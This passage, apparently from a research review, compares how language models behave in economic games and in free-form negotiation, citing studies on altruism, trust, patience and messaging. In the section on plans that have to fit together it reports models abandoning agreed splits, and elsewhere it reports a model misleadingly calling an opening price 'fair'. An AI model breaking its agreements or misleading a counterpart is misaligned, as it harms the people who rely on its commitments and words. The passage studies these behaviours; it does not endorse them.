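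### Generous in the tasks, selfish in the dilemmas

Without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and the other player's payoffs about equally in the elicitation tasks, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every dilemma. They also put much less weight on the environment in the dilemmas than in the elicitation tasks. Their weight on inequality was near zero in both.

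The difference in altruism matters a great deal for behavior. In a single round of the public-goods game above, contributing a token costs the model 0.4 and gives the partner 0.8, so with no environmental stakes it is worthwhile if

a × 0.8 > (1 − a) × 0.4

or whenever a is above one third. A model with the altruism estimated from the elicitation tasks would contribute all 10 tokens, and one with the altruism estimated from the dilemmas would contribute nothing.

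Abels and colleagues checked this against actual choices. They used preferences fitted only to the elicitation tasks to predict the last round of each dilemma, where planning no longer matters. All three models earned more for themselves than predicted in all three dilemmas. The error was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public-goods game, where the fitted preferences predicted a fairly balanced outcome but the models kept most of the money. In the other two dilemmas, partners often did well too, because preventing a collective loss or protecting the resource can also benefit a selfish player.

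So the level of generosity didn't carry over from one task to the other, even though both used tokens, had no conversation and involved no guessing about the partner. Several differences between the tasks might explain this. In most of the sharing tasks the recipient was passive and depended on the model, whereas the partner in a dilemma received 10 tokens every round and didn't have to rely on the model. Money for the environment went to a charity or to carbon permits in the elicitation tasks, but in the dilemmas the environment was only an abstract score. Reasoning effort may also have differed, since it was low in the elicitation tasks and the paper doesn't report the setting for the dilemmas.

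The persona experiments suggest that the elicitation tasks prompt some of the giving. When the instructions didn't favor the environment, the average estimated weight on it was 0.21 in the elicitation tasks, compared with 0.03 in the dilemmas. The models may have given partly because they were asked, like List's dictators, who gave when their only options were to give or not to give.

### What a strong instruction does in both

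Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas with different priorities. For example, one cared only about its own material outcome, and another gave equal consideration to itself and others. The personas test whether an instruction has the same effect in both kinds of task.

Strong instructions mostly did. The table gives the average estimates for personas at the two extremes.

| What the persona should value | Intended weight | Estimate from elicitation tasks | Estimate from dilemmas |
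|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own money, not the partner's | a = 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Only the partner's money, not its own | a = 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The largest possible payoff gap | q = −1 | −0.97 | −0.99 |
| The smallest possible payoff gap | q = 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

For Gemma and Qwen, a persona's altruism in the elicitation tasks correlated strongly with its altruism in the dilemmas. The elicitation tasks could therefore have shown whether an instruction would make either model more or less generous in the dilemmas, even though the same tasks gave the wrong level of altruism for a model without instructions.

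Milder differences between instructions had less visible effects. In the dilemmas, personas meant to give money a weight of one third had an average estimated weight of 0.47, and those meant to give it one half had 0.48. The task also affected how well an instruction worked. The purely environmental persona had an estimated environmental weight of 0.95 in the elicitation tasks and 0.99 in the dilemma with the threshold, but only 0.42 in the one with the shared resource. A purchasing agent is more likely to be told to "get a good price but keep the supplier happy" than to care only about the other side's money, so these results may overstate how well a game would predict the effect of ordinary instructions.

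Choices in one dilemma predicted choices in the others better than the elicitation tasks did. Abels and colleagues took all the numbers they had fitted in one dilemma, recalculated the value of each action under another dilemma's rules, and predicted the choices there without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of a near-perfect planner given the priorities each persona was supposed to have. The transferred predictions matched the chosen action at least as often as the planner's in 15 of 18 comparisons (three models and six pairs of dilemmas), and did better in all 18 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The dilemma with the threshold best predicted the other two, perhaps because it has something in common with each.

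The benchmark is fairly easy to beat because it assumes that a model follows its persona exactly and almost never makes a mistake. The three dilemmas are also very similar, with the same tokens, scripted partners and persona text. Prediction worked best when the second task closely resembled the first, as it did for the people who donated in the square in Barcelona. The elicitation tasks and the dilemmas differ more from haggling than from each other, since neither involves conversation, a hidden reservation price or a partner who adapts.

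### Expected and actual repayment in the trust game

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tried to predict a model's choices from its expectations. They wanted to find the model's "trustworthiness prior", which is the share of the money that the model, before seeing any evidence, expects a trustee to return.

Yan and colleagues measured this with a chain of questions. They ask the model to imagine that it is a researcher, show it how much five trustees returned, and ask it to predict the share that the next one will return. A computer then generates five new trustees who return that share on average, and the model predicts again. If a model's default expectation is 40 percent and the first five trustees return 80 percent, it might predict 70, then 62 after the next five, and so on towards 40. Because the model sees only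 five cases at a time, the starting share affects its predictions less with each round, and they move towards its default expectation. The researchers ran 270 such chains for each of 20 models, starting from shares between 10 and 90 percent.

Models differed a lot in how much they predicted trustees would return. GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to how human trustees behave, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns than people make. Some models' predictions had two peaks, consistent with two types of trustee.

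Yan and colleagues then tested predictions of how much GPT-4.1 would return as the trustee after seeing one earlier exchange. They made each prediction by combining that exchange with one of three priors: the model's own, one based on human data, or a uniform prior that treats every share as equally likely.

| Prior | Typical error in the predicted share | Correlation with GPT-4.1's choices |
|---|---|---|
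| Uniform | 16.1 points | 0.79 |
| Human | 12.7 points | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1's own | 11.9 points | 0.82 |

A prior has the most influence when the example is extreme. If the earlier trustee received 15 dollars and returned nothing, the predicted share with a uniform prior is (0 + 1) / (15 + 2), or 6 percent. The human data have a mean of 37 percent and a standard deviation of 11 points. Using them as the prior is equivalent to having already seen about 17 dollars, of which 6.3 came back, so the predicted share is 6.3 / (17 + 15), or about 20 percent.

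GPT-4.1's own prior gave the best predictions, but only by 0.8 points over the human prior. The correlation was already 0.79 with the uniform prior, so most of the correlation came from GPT-4.1 following the example in its prompt. The small gain isn't surprising, since Yan and colleagues tested the model whose expectations were most like people's. A model with unusual expectations, such as GPT-5.2, would have been a better test of whether its own prior adds anything.

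In this experiment, GPT-4.1 repaid roughly as much as it expected others to repay. But the two tasks were very similar, since both concerned the same game and gave the model an example to go on. Because the experiment tested only one model, it can't show whether models that expect more repayment also repay more.

### From splitting money to haggling over a price

Other researchers have had the same models both split a sum and haggle. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early platform for such experiments, and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 on it. These models are long out of date, but one of the experiments shows that a small change can alter a model's behavior.

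In the ordinary ultimatum game, GPT-4 accepted almost any offer above zero. Bianchi and colleagues then added a turn. The first player made a proposal, the second player made a counterproposal, and the first player had to accept it or leave both with nothing. The final decision has the same payoffs as in the ordinary game, so a model that accepts one dollar out of ten there should also accept it here. Instead, GPT-4 became less likely to accept as the offer got smaller.

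GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its reasoning, so it may have remembered the textbook answer and failed to apply it to the unfamiliar version. The extra turn could also matter, since a player who has just proposed a split may judge the reply against it. Either way, the lowest offer GPT-4 would accept in the one-shot game poorly predicted the lowest it would accept after one round of counteroffers.

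Bianchi and colleagues also ran longer versions in which the models exchanged messages. In the ultimatum game, GPT models opened with offers about 10 dollars higher, out of 100, than Claude models did. Claude 2.1 did best as the first player, keeping more than 60 dollars on average against every opponent. The models also haggled over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. GPT-4 was the toughest buyer, although the GPT models' higher opening offers in the ultimatum game would have suggested a softer one. It paid 41 on average, which left the seller 5 percent of the surplus.

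Instructions had more consistent effects. Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4, as the second player, either to be cunning and insult its opponent or to pretend to be desperate. With either persona, it beat its opponent more often than it did without one in the ultimatum game, in haggling and in a third game about trading resources. In the ultimatum game, the cunning version got the larger share in 82 percent of the games that didn't end in a tie, but its average payoff stayed at about 49 dollars because more negotiations broke down.

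Sinha and colleagues used the same platform for their multilingual experiment, with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Every model played every other model in both positions, so readers can compare the average result of moving first in the ultimatum game with the average result of moving first as a seller.

In English, the first player in the ultimatum game ended up with 62 units on average and the second with 36, so the first player got 63 percent of the money paid out. When the same four models haggled, the seller also moved first but got only 36 percent of the surplus. Conversation length can't explain the difference, since both tasks took about three rounds.

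The order of the two OpenAI models also changed. GPT-4o won less often than GPT-3.5 as the first player in the ultimatum game. As a seller, it captured between 19.1 and 20 of the 20 units of surplus, while GPT-3.5 got less than 1. (GPT-3.5 may have done even worse. The paper credits it with gains of 26 to 28 as a buyer, but these figures seem to belong to whoever bought from it, which would mean that it sold below cost.)

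Changing the language affected each task differently. Gujarati made agreement less likely in the ultimatum game but not in haggling, where the models reached a deal 97 percent of the time in English and 99 percent in Gujarati. In the third game, each player had 30 items of two kinds and tried to end up with as many as possible. The models traded 16 items on average in English and almost 19 in the other languages, but each side still finished with about 30. Trading can't increase the total of 60, so the game isn't cooperative under its stated goal, although Sinha and colleagues describe it that way.

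These ultimatum games allow counteroffers and messages, which makes them short negotiations. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* and the multilingual experiment are therefore better evidence on whether one kind of bargaining predicts another than on whether a constrained choice predicts bargaining. *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) has a sharper contrast between its two interactive environments. One is a one-shot ultimatum game, and the other is open-ended Nash bargaining, in which two parties try to agree on a division and get their fallback payoffs if they fail.

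A model that gives the other side different shares in these two tasks is not necessarily inconsistent, because the same selfish player could leave the other side almost nothing in the ultimatum game and half in Nash bargaining. When two selfish players understand the ultimatum game, the proposer should end up with almost everything. The standard solution for Nash bargaining is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. With 100 dollars and no fallback on either side, each gets 50. If one side has a fallback of 20 dollars, it gets 60 and the other gets 40.

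### Thirteen models ranked in two kinds of bargaining

The best data for comparing rankings come from *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), in which 13 models played each other in about 80,000 games of three kinds. In the first, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum, which usually loses value with each delay. In the second, a seller and a buyer take turns naming a price. In the third, a seller tries to persuade a buyer that a product is good. Some games allowed free-form messages, and others allowed only structured offers.

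Shapira and colleagues estimated how much each model gained in each role, after adjusting for the rules and the opponents. Little of the models' ranking by these gains carried over from splitting a sum to haggling. With 13 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.56 to be statistically significant.

| What is compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Splitting a sum: moving first and moving second | 0.58 |
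| Haggling: selling and buying | 0.31 |
| Moving first in both: splitting a sum and selling | 0.25 |
| Moving second in both: splitting a sum and buying | 0.00 |

Some models' rankings differed greatly between splitting a sum and negotiating a sale. Mistral Large ranked eleventh as the second player when splitting a sum but first as a buyer. Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for last as the second player and ranked second as a buyer. Llama 3.1 405B ranked ninth in both positions when splitting a sum, but first as a seller and third as a buyer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more consistent and ranked in the top four in every role.

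Measurement error explains part of this. As sellers, most models gained 2 to 4 points more than the baseline, with a margin of error of 0.6 points, so chance could easily reorder the middle of the ranking. But chance can't easily explain Mistral Large's rise from near the bottom to the top.

Success as a seller correlated only weakly with success as a buyer (0.31), so negotiation may not be a single ability or character trait that a game could predict. Even within one role, the best choice of model depended on the opponent. Mistral Large, for example, did poorly on average as the first player in splitting a sum, but it got more than any other model when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the second player.

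Haggling in *GLEE* also tests whether a model walks away from bad deals, which splitting a sum doesn't. Shapira and colleagues gave the seller and the buyer one of four possible valuations each, and the buyer values the item more than the seller in only six of the 16 combinations. In four the valuations are equal, and in the other six at least one side loses money on any sale. A good result therefore depends heavily on refusing bad deals. When two players split a sum, any positive share beats no agreement, so a friendly player who always says yes never does worse than with no deal.

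The 3,405 people who played against the models had equally uneven results. When splitting a sum, they gained more than any model as the first player and less than any model as the second. They were worst in both haggling roles and best in both persuasion roles. Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference between first and second players to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. When a model opened against a person, its first offer correlated at 0.63 with its final payoff. When a person opened against a model, the correlation was 0.18.

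These rankings measure how much each model gained. As with the payoffs in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, a low rank could mean that a model was too soft or too tough. A ranking by the share each model left to the other side might carry over from one kind of task to the other better or worse than these rankings do.

### Why more games don't make up for too few models

More games let a study measure each model more precisely, but each model still counts only once when the study compares rankings. *GLEE* has 80,000 games but only 13 data points, one per model, for each correlation. Its correlation of 0.25 between splitting a sum and selling is compatible with a true value between about −0.35 and 0.70, so the two rankings might be quite similar or partly reversed.

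Bianchi and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues tested four models, and Abels and colleagues tested three. These are too few to establish whether rankings carry over from one kind of task to the other, however many games they ran. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match or reverse each other perfectly 8 percent of the time. With three models, this would happen a third of the time. Even a perfect match is therefore not significant at the 5 percent level with so few models. With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at that level.

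A study would need about 29 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the models as independent. The 13 models in *GLEE* come from six developers, and four are versions of Google's Gemini. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did, so another version from the same family adds less information than a model from a new developer.

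Yan and colleagues came closest to having enough models. They measured how much repayment 20 models expected, and with that many, a correlation of about 0.44 would be significant. Running the same 20 models as trustees would have shown whether those that expect the most repayment also repay the most.

Comparing instructions within one model avoids the shortage of models. Abels and colleagues tested each model with 23 personas that had defined priorities, so they could say much more about whether an instruction has the same effect in two tasks than about whether models rank in the same order in both. But the researchers wrote the differences between personas into the prompts. The results therefore show how reliably a model acts out a described character in different settings, not whether models without such instructions have lasting differences of their own.

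## Experiments that switch conversation on and off

Splitting a sum and haggling over a price differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from conversation. A few experiments change only the conversation by having the same models bargain under the same rules, once with messages and once with only offers. When the models bargain over money, removing the messages usually changes the average deal very little, although it changes some models' results a lot. Messages matter far more when two models have to coordinate their plans.

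### A supply contract with and without messages

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the most detailed of the bargaining experiments. A manufacturer sells goods that cost 30 each to make to a retailer, who resells them for 60 each. The two have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high (80 units on average) or low (40 on average). The manufacturer knows that high and low demand are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree.

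When demand is high, the best order is 80 units. Demand sometimes falls short of that, so the retailer can expect to sell about 76 units and take in about 4,560. Making the goods costs 2,400, so the surplus is about 2,160. A payment of 3,480 would split it evenly.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen. In the main part of the experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself 240 times and could send a free-form message with every offer. The researchers then repeated all these negotiations without messages.

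Messages helped the models reach slightly better deals. The models agreed 98.9 percent of the time with messages and 96.4 percent without them, and their share of the possible surplus was 95.4 percent with messages and 92.8 percent without. The strongest model from each company always reached a deal with or without messages, so the extra agreements came from the weaker models.

The buyer's average share of the surplus barely changed, at 53.5 percent with messages and 54.8 percent without. Individual models changed more:

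| Model | Buyer's share with messages | Buyer's share without messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% |

Four of these changes are statistically significant. Without messages, buyers did better when the model was GPT-5-mini or GPT-4o-mini and worse when it was Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash. These changes largely cancel out in the average.

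The figures for GPT-4o-mini are hard to interpret. With messages, about a third of its deals lost money for one side, despite instructions in the prompt to refuse such deals. The buyer's share of the surplus is negative when the buyer loses money and above 100 percent when the seller does, so a few extreme deals can shift the average a long way.

With messages, the average buyer's share was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Qwen. Without messages, the averages were 52 percent for OpenAI, 46 percent for Google and 67 percent for Qwen, so Qwen stayed highest but OpenAI and Google swapped places. Liang and Xu conclude that the ordering persists without messages, which is true of the three strongest models but not of these averages.

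Across the nine models in the table, the rank correlation between bargaining with messages and bargaining without them is 0.48, which is not statistically significant with so few models. Excluding GPT-4o-mini, it is 0.76, which is just significant. In *GLEE*, the rankings for splitting a sum and for selling correlated at only 0.25. Bargaining without messages may therefore be a better guide to bargaining with them than splitting a sum is, but both studies have too few models to be sure.

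### The patience written into the prompt

Liang and Xu also told both sides how much delay would reduce profits. Each player had a patience number between 0 and 1, and every round after the first multiplied its profit by that number. A profit of 1,000 agreed in round three is worth 810 to a player with a patience of 0.9, but only 160 to a player with 0.4.

In theory, patience determines how the surplus is divided. Suppose that both sides know the demand. Let b be the buyer's share when the buyer makes the offer, and s the seller's share when the seller makes it. A player who refuses an offer can make the next one, so each offer has to give the other side exactly what waiting is worth:

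1 − b = (seller's patience) × s

1 − s = (buyer's patience) × b

Solving the two equations gives

b = (1 − seller's patience) / (1 − buyer's patience × seller's patience)

A buyer with a patience of 0.9 who makes the first offer to a seller with a patience of 0.4 gets 0.6 / 0.64, or 94 percent. If the numbers are reversed, the buyer gets 16 percent. The theory for hidden demand is more complicated but gives similar results. Averaged over the experiment's conditions, it predicts 91 percent for the patient buyer and 13 percent for the impatient one.

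The models' buyers got 71 and 40 percent. Patience shifted the division in the right direction, but only about 40 percent as much as the theory predicts, and all nine models stayed closer to an even split.

According to Liang and Xu, patience explained 90 percent of the variation in division that their design produced, but it explained 14 percent of the total variation in buyers' shares. The four factors they analyzed (patience, the model's capability tier, the level of demand and who made the first offer) together explained 15 percent. The analysis left out the provider, although changing from OpenAI's models to Qwen moved the average buyer's share by 30 points, about as much as the 31 points from changing which side was impatient.

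The dictator and ultimatum games have no equivalent of this patience number, so at best they could predict how two models compare when both have the same patience.

Liang and Xu ran another 540 negotiations with all mention of patience removed from the prompt. The models took longer to agree, about 4.0 rounds instead of 3.4, but Qwen's buyers still got the largest share (73 percent), followed by Google's (49 percent) and OpenAI's (40 percent).

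A firm can also give its agent a patience number that differs from what delay really costs the firm. When the true number was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers when the prompt gave the true number, but five of the nine earned more as buyers when it understated their patience. GPT-5-mini earned about 234 more units of profit as a buyer when the prompt gave 0.7. These gains are surprising because impatience should weaken a buyer's position. Negotiations ended sooner when the buyer was less patient, however, which saves some of the cost of delay. The measured gains are probably too high because Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings using the same negotiations from which they calculated the gain.

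### A tough buyer can be a soft seller

In self-play, a high buyer's share could mean that the model is a tough buyer or that it is a soft seller. To separate the two, Liang and Xu paired the strongest models from the three companies with one another, always with messages. Combined with the self-play results, their figures give the buyer's share for every pairing:

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
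|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max is the toughest buyer and the softest seller, whichever model it faces. GPT-5.2 is always the softest buyer, but as a seller it is at least as firm as Gemini 3 Pro.

Qwen3-Max seems to favor whoever is buying, whether that is itself or its opponent, whereas a generous model should make concessions in both roles. As a seller, it tended to respond with prices based on its cost plus a margin, which could be a pricing habit rather than concern for the buyer. The dictator game couldn't reveal this pattern because it has no buyer or seller. In *GLEE*, too, success as a seller was only weakly related to success as a buyer.

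### Selling a house by conversation or by numbers

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people negotiated the price of a house. The asking price was $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so a price of $230,000 would split the surplus evenly. The human data came from an earlier experiment. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated with copies of itself, either in conversation or by exchanging only numbers.

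| Who negotiated | Median price in conversation | Median price with numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

Conversation changed each median price by at most 500 dollars, or 5 percent of the surplus. With or without conversation, people split the surplus about evenly, and two of the models gave all of it to the buyer. Prices also varied little within each condition, with the middle half of the deals falling within a range of about 2,000 dollars.

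The prompts may explain why the models' prices were so low. The paper includes buyer prompts from a later part of the experiment that set a target price of 225,000 dollars. If the prompts in the first part did the same, buyers who insisted on that price were following instructions. This would not explain why sellers accepted it, since 225,000 dollars was their limit and they gained nothing at that price.

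In the later part, Shah and colleagues varied how much bargaining power each side had and whether the prompt described the house and recent sales nearby. GPT-4.1-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios without these details, and between $230,000 and about $234,000 with them. The details therefore affected this model's prices much more than the chance to talk did.

### Doing better without the other side's messages

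When two models bargain without messages, neither can try to persuade the other or learn from what the other says. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, looked separately at how a model responds to the other side's words. In their test, TERMS-Bench, a language model haggles over a price with a computer program that has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Fixed rules determine the program's offers. GPT-5.2 puts each decision into words, but the wording never affects the program's decisions.

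The researchers tested each of 13 models in 1,800 negotiations. In a third of these, no price could benefit both sides. In the rest, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 69 percent of the surplus, and GPT-4o-mini did worst, with 19 percent. A simple rule that closed 30 percent of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each offer got 39 percent.

The tone of the program's messages reflects its hidden stance in some versions but reveals little in others. All 13 models got a smaller share of the surplus when the tone was informative, by 1 to 7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues argue that warm messages led models to concede too much and that pressure made them behave erratically.

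But two of the three simple rules tested for comparison also got 3 to 4 points less in these versions, even though the rules can't read messages. Some of the difference may therefore come from the offers the program happened to make rather than its words.

A cleaner test switches off the program's messages and leaves everything else unchanged. Zhang and colleagues did this with three models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and six versions of the program. In five versions, the models did as well or better without the messages. They did worse without them in the version whose offers depend heavily on how the model behaves. Zhang and colleagues explain that in this version the wording was the only informative signal.

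These models had trouble using even reliable information, which may help explain how a negotiator could do better with less of it. In another experiment, the researchers told the models how likely each possible reservation price, urgency and stance was, given the program's behavior so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1 percent of the gap between its usual results and the best possible play. GPT-4o-mini did worse with the extra information than without it. The strongest models' own guesses about the program also failed to improve over ten rounds. A model that can't use information to make better offers gains little from reading messages, but their tone may still influence it.

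A negotiator's words can also mislead about how hard it is bargaining. In one negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6, whose reservation price was 49.6, was selling an item to a buyer who would pay up to 82.6. Claude called its first price of 88 "a fair starting point", although the buyer would have lost money by accepting it. They settled on 79, which gave Claude 89 percent of the surplus.

The models' negotiating results were fairly stable. The share a model got when it reached a deal varied less than half as much across the six versions of the program as between models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with ones based on Amazon products, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.90 across eleven models. So if economic games don't predict how models rank in this kind of haggling, it can't be because the haggling results are mostly noise.

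### Plans that have to fit together

Talk has a much larger effect in tasks where both sides lose if their plans clash. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) gave two models a shared stock of resources such as wood and stone. Each model also had private projects, for example one that turned 3 wood and 2 stone into 50 points. The models ordered resources at the same time, and neither earned anything if their combined orders exceeded the stock of any resource. In the version with talk, each model could send up to five messages before ordering.

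The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each could find the best joint plan when it worked alone and saw both sets of projects, so any failure had to come from the interaction. In the most competitive version, the two models together could earn only half of what they could have earned if each had the whole stock to itself.

| Result in a round | Competitive, no talk | Competitive, with talk | Compatible goals, no talk | Compatible goals, with talk |
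|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders stayed within the stock | 21.8% | 69.5% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| Models reached the best joint result | 7.5% | 33.0% | 39.7% | 70.2% |
| Joint earnings, as a share of the maximum | 18.0% | 63.2% | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Letting the models talk more than tripled their joint earnings in the competitive version. It also helped when their goals were fully compatible, because there were often several good plans and the models had to choose the same one. Without messages, neither model could learn what the other needed before the first round of orders.

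Even when they could talk, the models missed the best result in two thirds of competitive rounds, partly because they sometimes split a resource equally when an unequal split would have earned more. They split equally in 12.5 percent of all rounds, and about half of these rounds fell short of the best result. When Yao and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's projects, the share of rounds with a wasteful equal split fell from 5.0 to 1.7 percent. The models therefore used at least some equal splits as a shortcut when they didn't know what the other model needed, so an equal split in a negotiation is weak evidence that a model values equality.

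Models also broke agreements. Yao and colleagues had a language model label the conversations, and it found an abandoned agreement in 42 percent of the rounds where orders exceeded the stock. In some of these rounds, a model proposed a split and then ordered something else. The labels agreed only moderately with human judgments, so the exact figure is uncertain. Showing the models each other's projects hardly changed how often they abandoned agreements, which suggests missing information wasn't the main cause.

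### Messages in repeated games

Short messages can also change how models play simple games used to measure cooperation. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself, in either the prisoner's dilemma or one of three other games with two options. In half the runs, each player sent a one-sentence message before choosing.

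Players switched options from one round to the next 64 percent of the time without messages and 19 percent of the time with them. A player who cooperates with the same probability p in every round, regardless of what happened before, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. Random choice of this kind therefore can't explain the 64 percent rate.

Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B usually switched between the two options every round, even in a game where cooperating always earned more. Messages largely stopped this switching. They also raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Messages reduced switching much less for the other two models, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B. In five of the 96 combinations of model, game and cover story, messages made switching more common.

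A model that alternates between cooperating and defecting has a cooperation rate of 50 percent, so a mechanical pattern can be mistaken for a moderate willingness to cooperate. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such games to measure character. The models tested are small, and larger ones may not behave this way.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied conversation between people and a much stronger model, GPT-5.2. In the experiment, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against either the model or another person. After each round, the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing. Against the model, people cooperated in 49 percent of rounds without chat and in 84 percent when they could chat before the first round. Letting them chat before every round raised this only to 85 percent.

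GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of 89 to 100 percent of games, with or without chat. It had little room to become more cooperative, so the large increase in first-round cooperation came from the people. The sessions without chat took place at a different university from the sessions in which people chatted with the model, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of 35 points.

GPT-5.2 was also among the models that defected almost every time in CoopEval, where it played one-shot dilemmas and was told to maximize its own points. The prospect of future rounds and the different instructions seem to have affected its opening move far more than conversation did.

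People almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish, so anyone reading only their messages would have overestimated how often they punished.

### What messages add to the offers

The theory of cheap talk helps explain when messages matter. A listener has good reason to believe a message if the speaker would gain nothing by lying. In the resource game, a model that needs stone has a reason to say so, because both players earn nothing if their orders clash. When haggling, a seller whose item cost 60 would gain by convincing the buyer that it cost 80. A careful buyer should give that claim little weight and focus more on the seller's offers, which the seller has to honor if the buyer accepts.

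This fits the difference between the resource game and the house sale. Talk more than tripled earnings in the competitive version of the resource game, but changed the median house price by 500 dollars at most. The supply contract is somewhere in between. The two sides compete over the payment, but both gain from finding the right quantity, and only the buyer knows the demand. Messages slightly increased the total surplus and barely changed how it was divided on average.

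The theory doesn't explain every model. GPT-5-mini's sellers kept 9 percentage points more of the surplus when both sides could talk, and some models in TERMS-Bench did better when they couldn't read the other side's messages. For these models, a test without conversation would mismeasure how tough they are.

For most models, though, the lack of conversation in dictator and ultimatum games is probably not the main reason they predict haggling so poorly. The average division was nearly the same when the negotiations were run without messages, and those versions still had several turns, hidden information, and a buyer and a seller. The roles, the hidden information, and details of the instructions, such as the stated patience, are more likely explanations.

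Conversation could matter more in negotiations over several issues, where the two sides must learn each other's priorities. The house sale and TERMS-Bench don't test this because they involve only a price, and the supply contract doesn't because its only private information is about demand. Liang and Xu point out that in a large contest of open-ended negotiations, the warmth of an agent's language affected the outcome.

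## Tournaments of free-form negotiation

Most of the experiments on messages paired a model with a copy of itself. A tournament pairs it with many opponents over the same items, which helps to explain uneven splits. A seller that takes 80 percent of the surplus may be a strong negotiator, may have faced a weak buyer, or may give no weight to the buyer's gain. The result of haggling depends on both skill, the ability to get good terms when trying to, and fairness, a willingness to leave the other side something for its own sake. The dictator game mostly leaves out skill because one player sets the split alone.

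In most tournaments, every agent is told to get the best result for itself, so an agent that gives a lot away is more likely to be negotiating badly than being kind.

### How sellers find out what a buyer will pay

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations over products from Craigslist and Amazon. Each side knew only its own reservation price. Agents could message each other freely, but they made binding offers through a separate command, so a price mentioned in conversation could not be mistaken for an offer. Each negotiation lasted up to ten rounds.

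Five models, all from 2025, each negotiated as buyer and as seller with every model, including itself. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings. In 200 of these, no price could benefit both sides. The table covers the other 400, and the shares are averages over completed deals.

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller |
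|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

Bergemann and colleagues attribute these results to price discrimination, charging different buyers different prices for the same thing. Suppose an item costs the seller 60. One buyer values it at 100 and another at 70, and the seller can't tell them apart. At a fixed price of 95, the seller sells only to the first buyer and gains 35. At a fixed price of 65, it sells to both but gains only 10. If it starts at 120 and comes down in steps, the first buyer may agree at 95 while the second holds out until 68, and the seller gains 43 in total. This works only if buyers who value the item more agree sooner. If the first buyer waited too, it would also pay 68.

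As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded fastest, closing 55 percent of the gap between its price and its cost each round, but it could still be asking for more than the others because it started higher. With a cost of 60, o3 would ask for 182, then 115, then 85. A seller with the same cost that opened at 120 and closed half the gap each round would ask for 90 and then 75 in the next two rounds.

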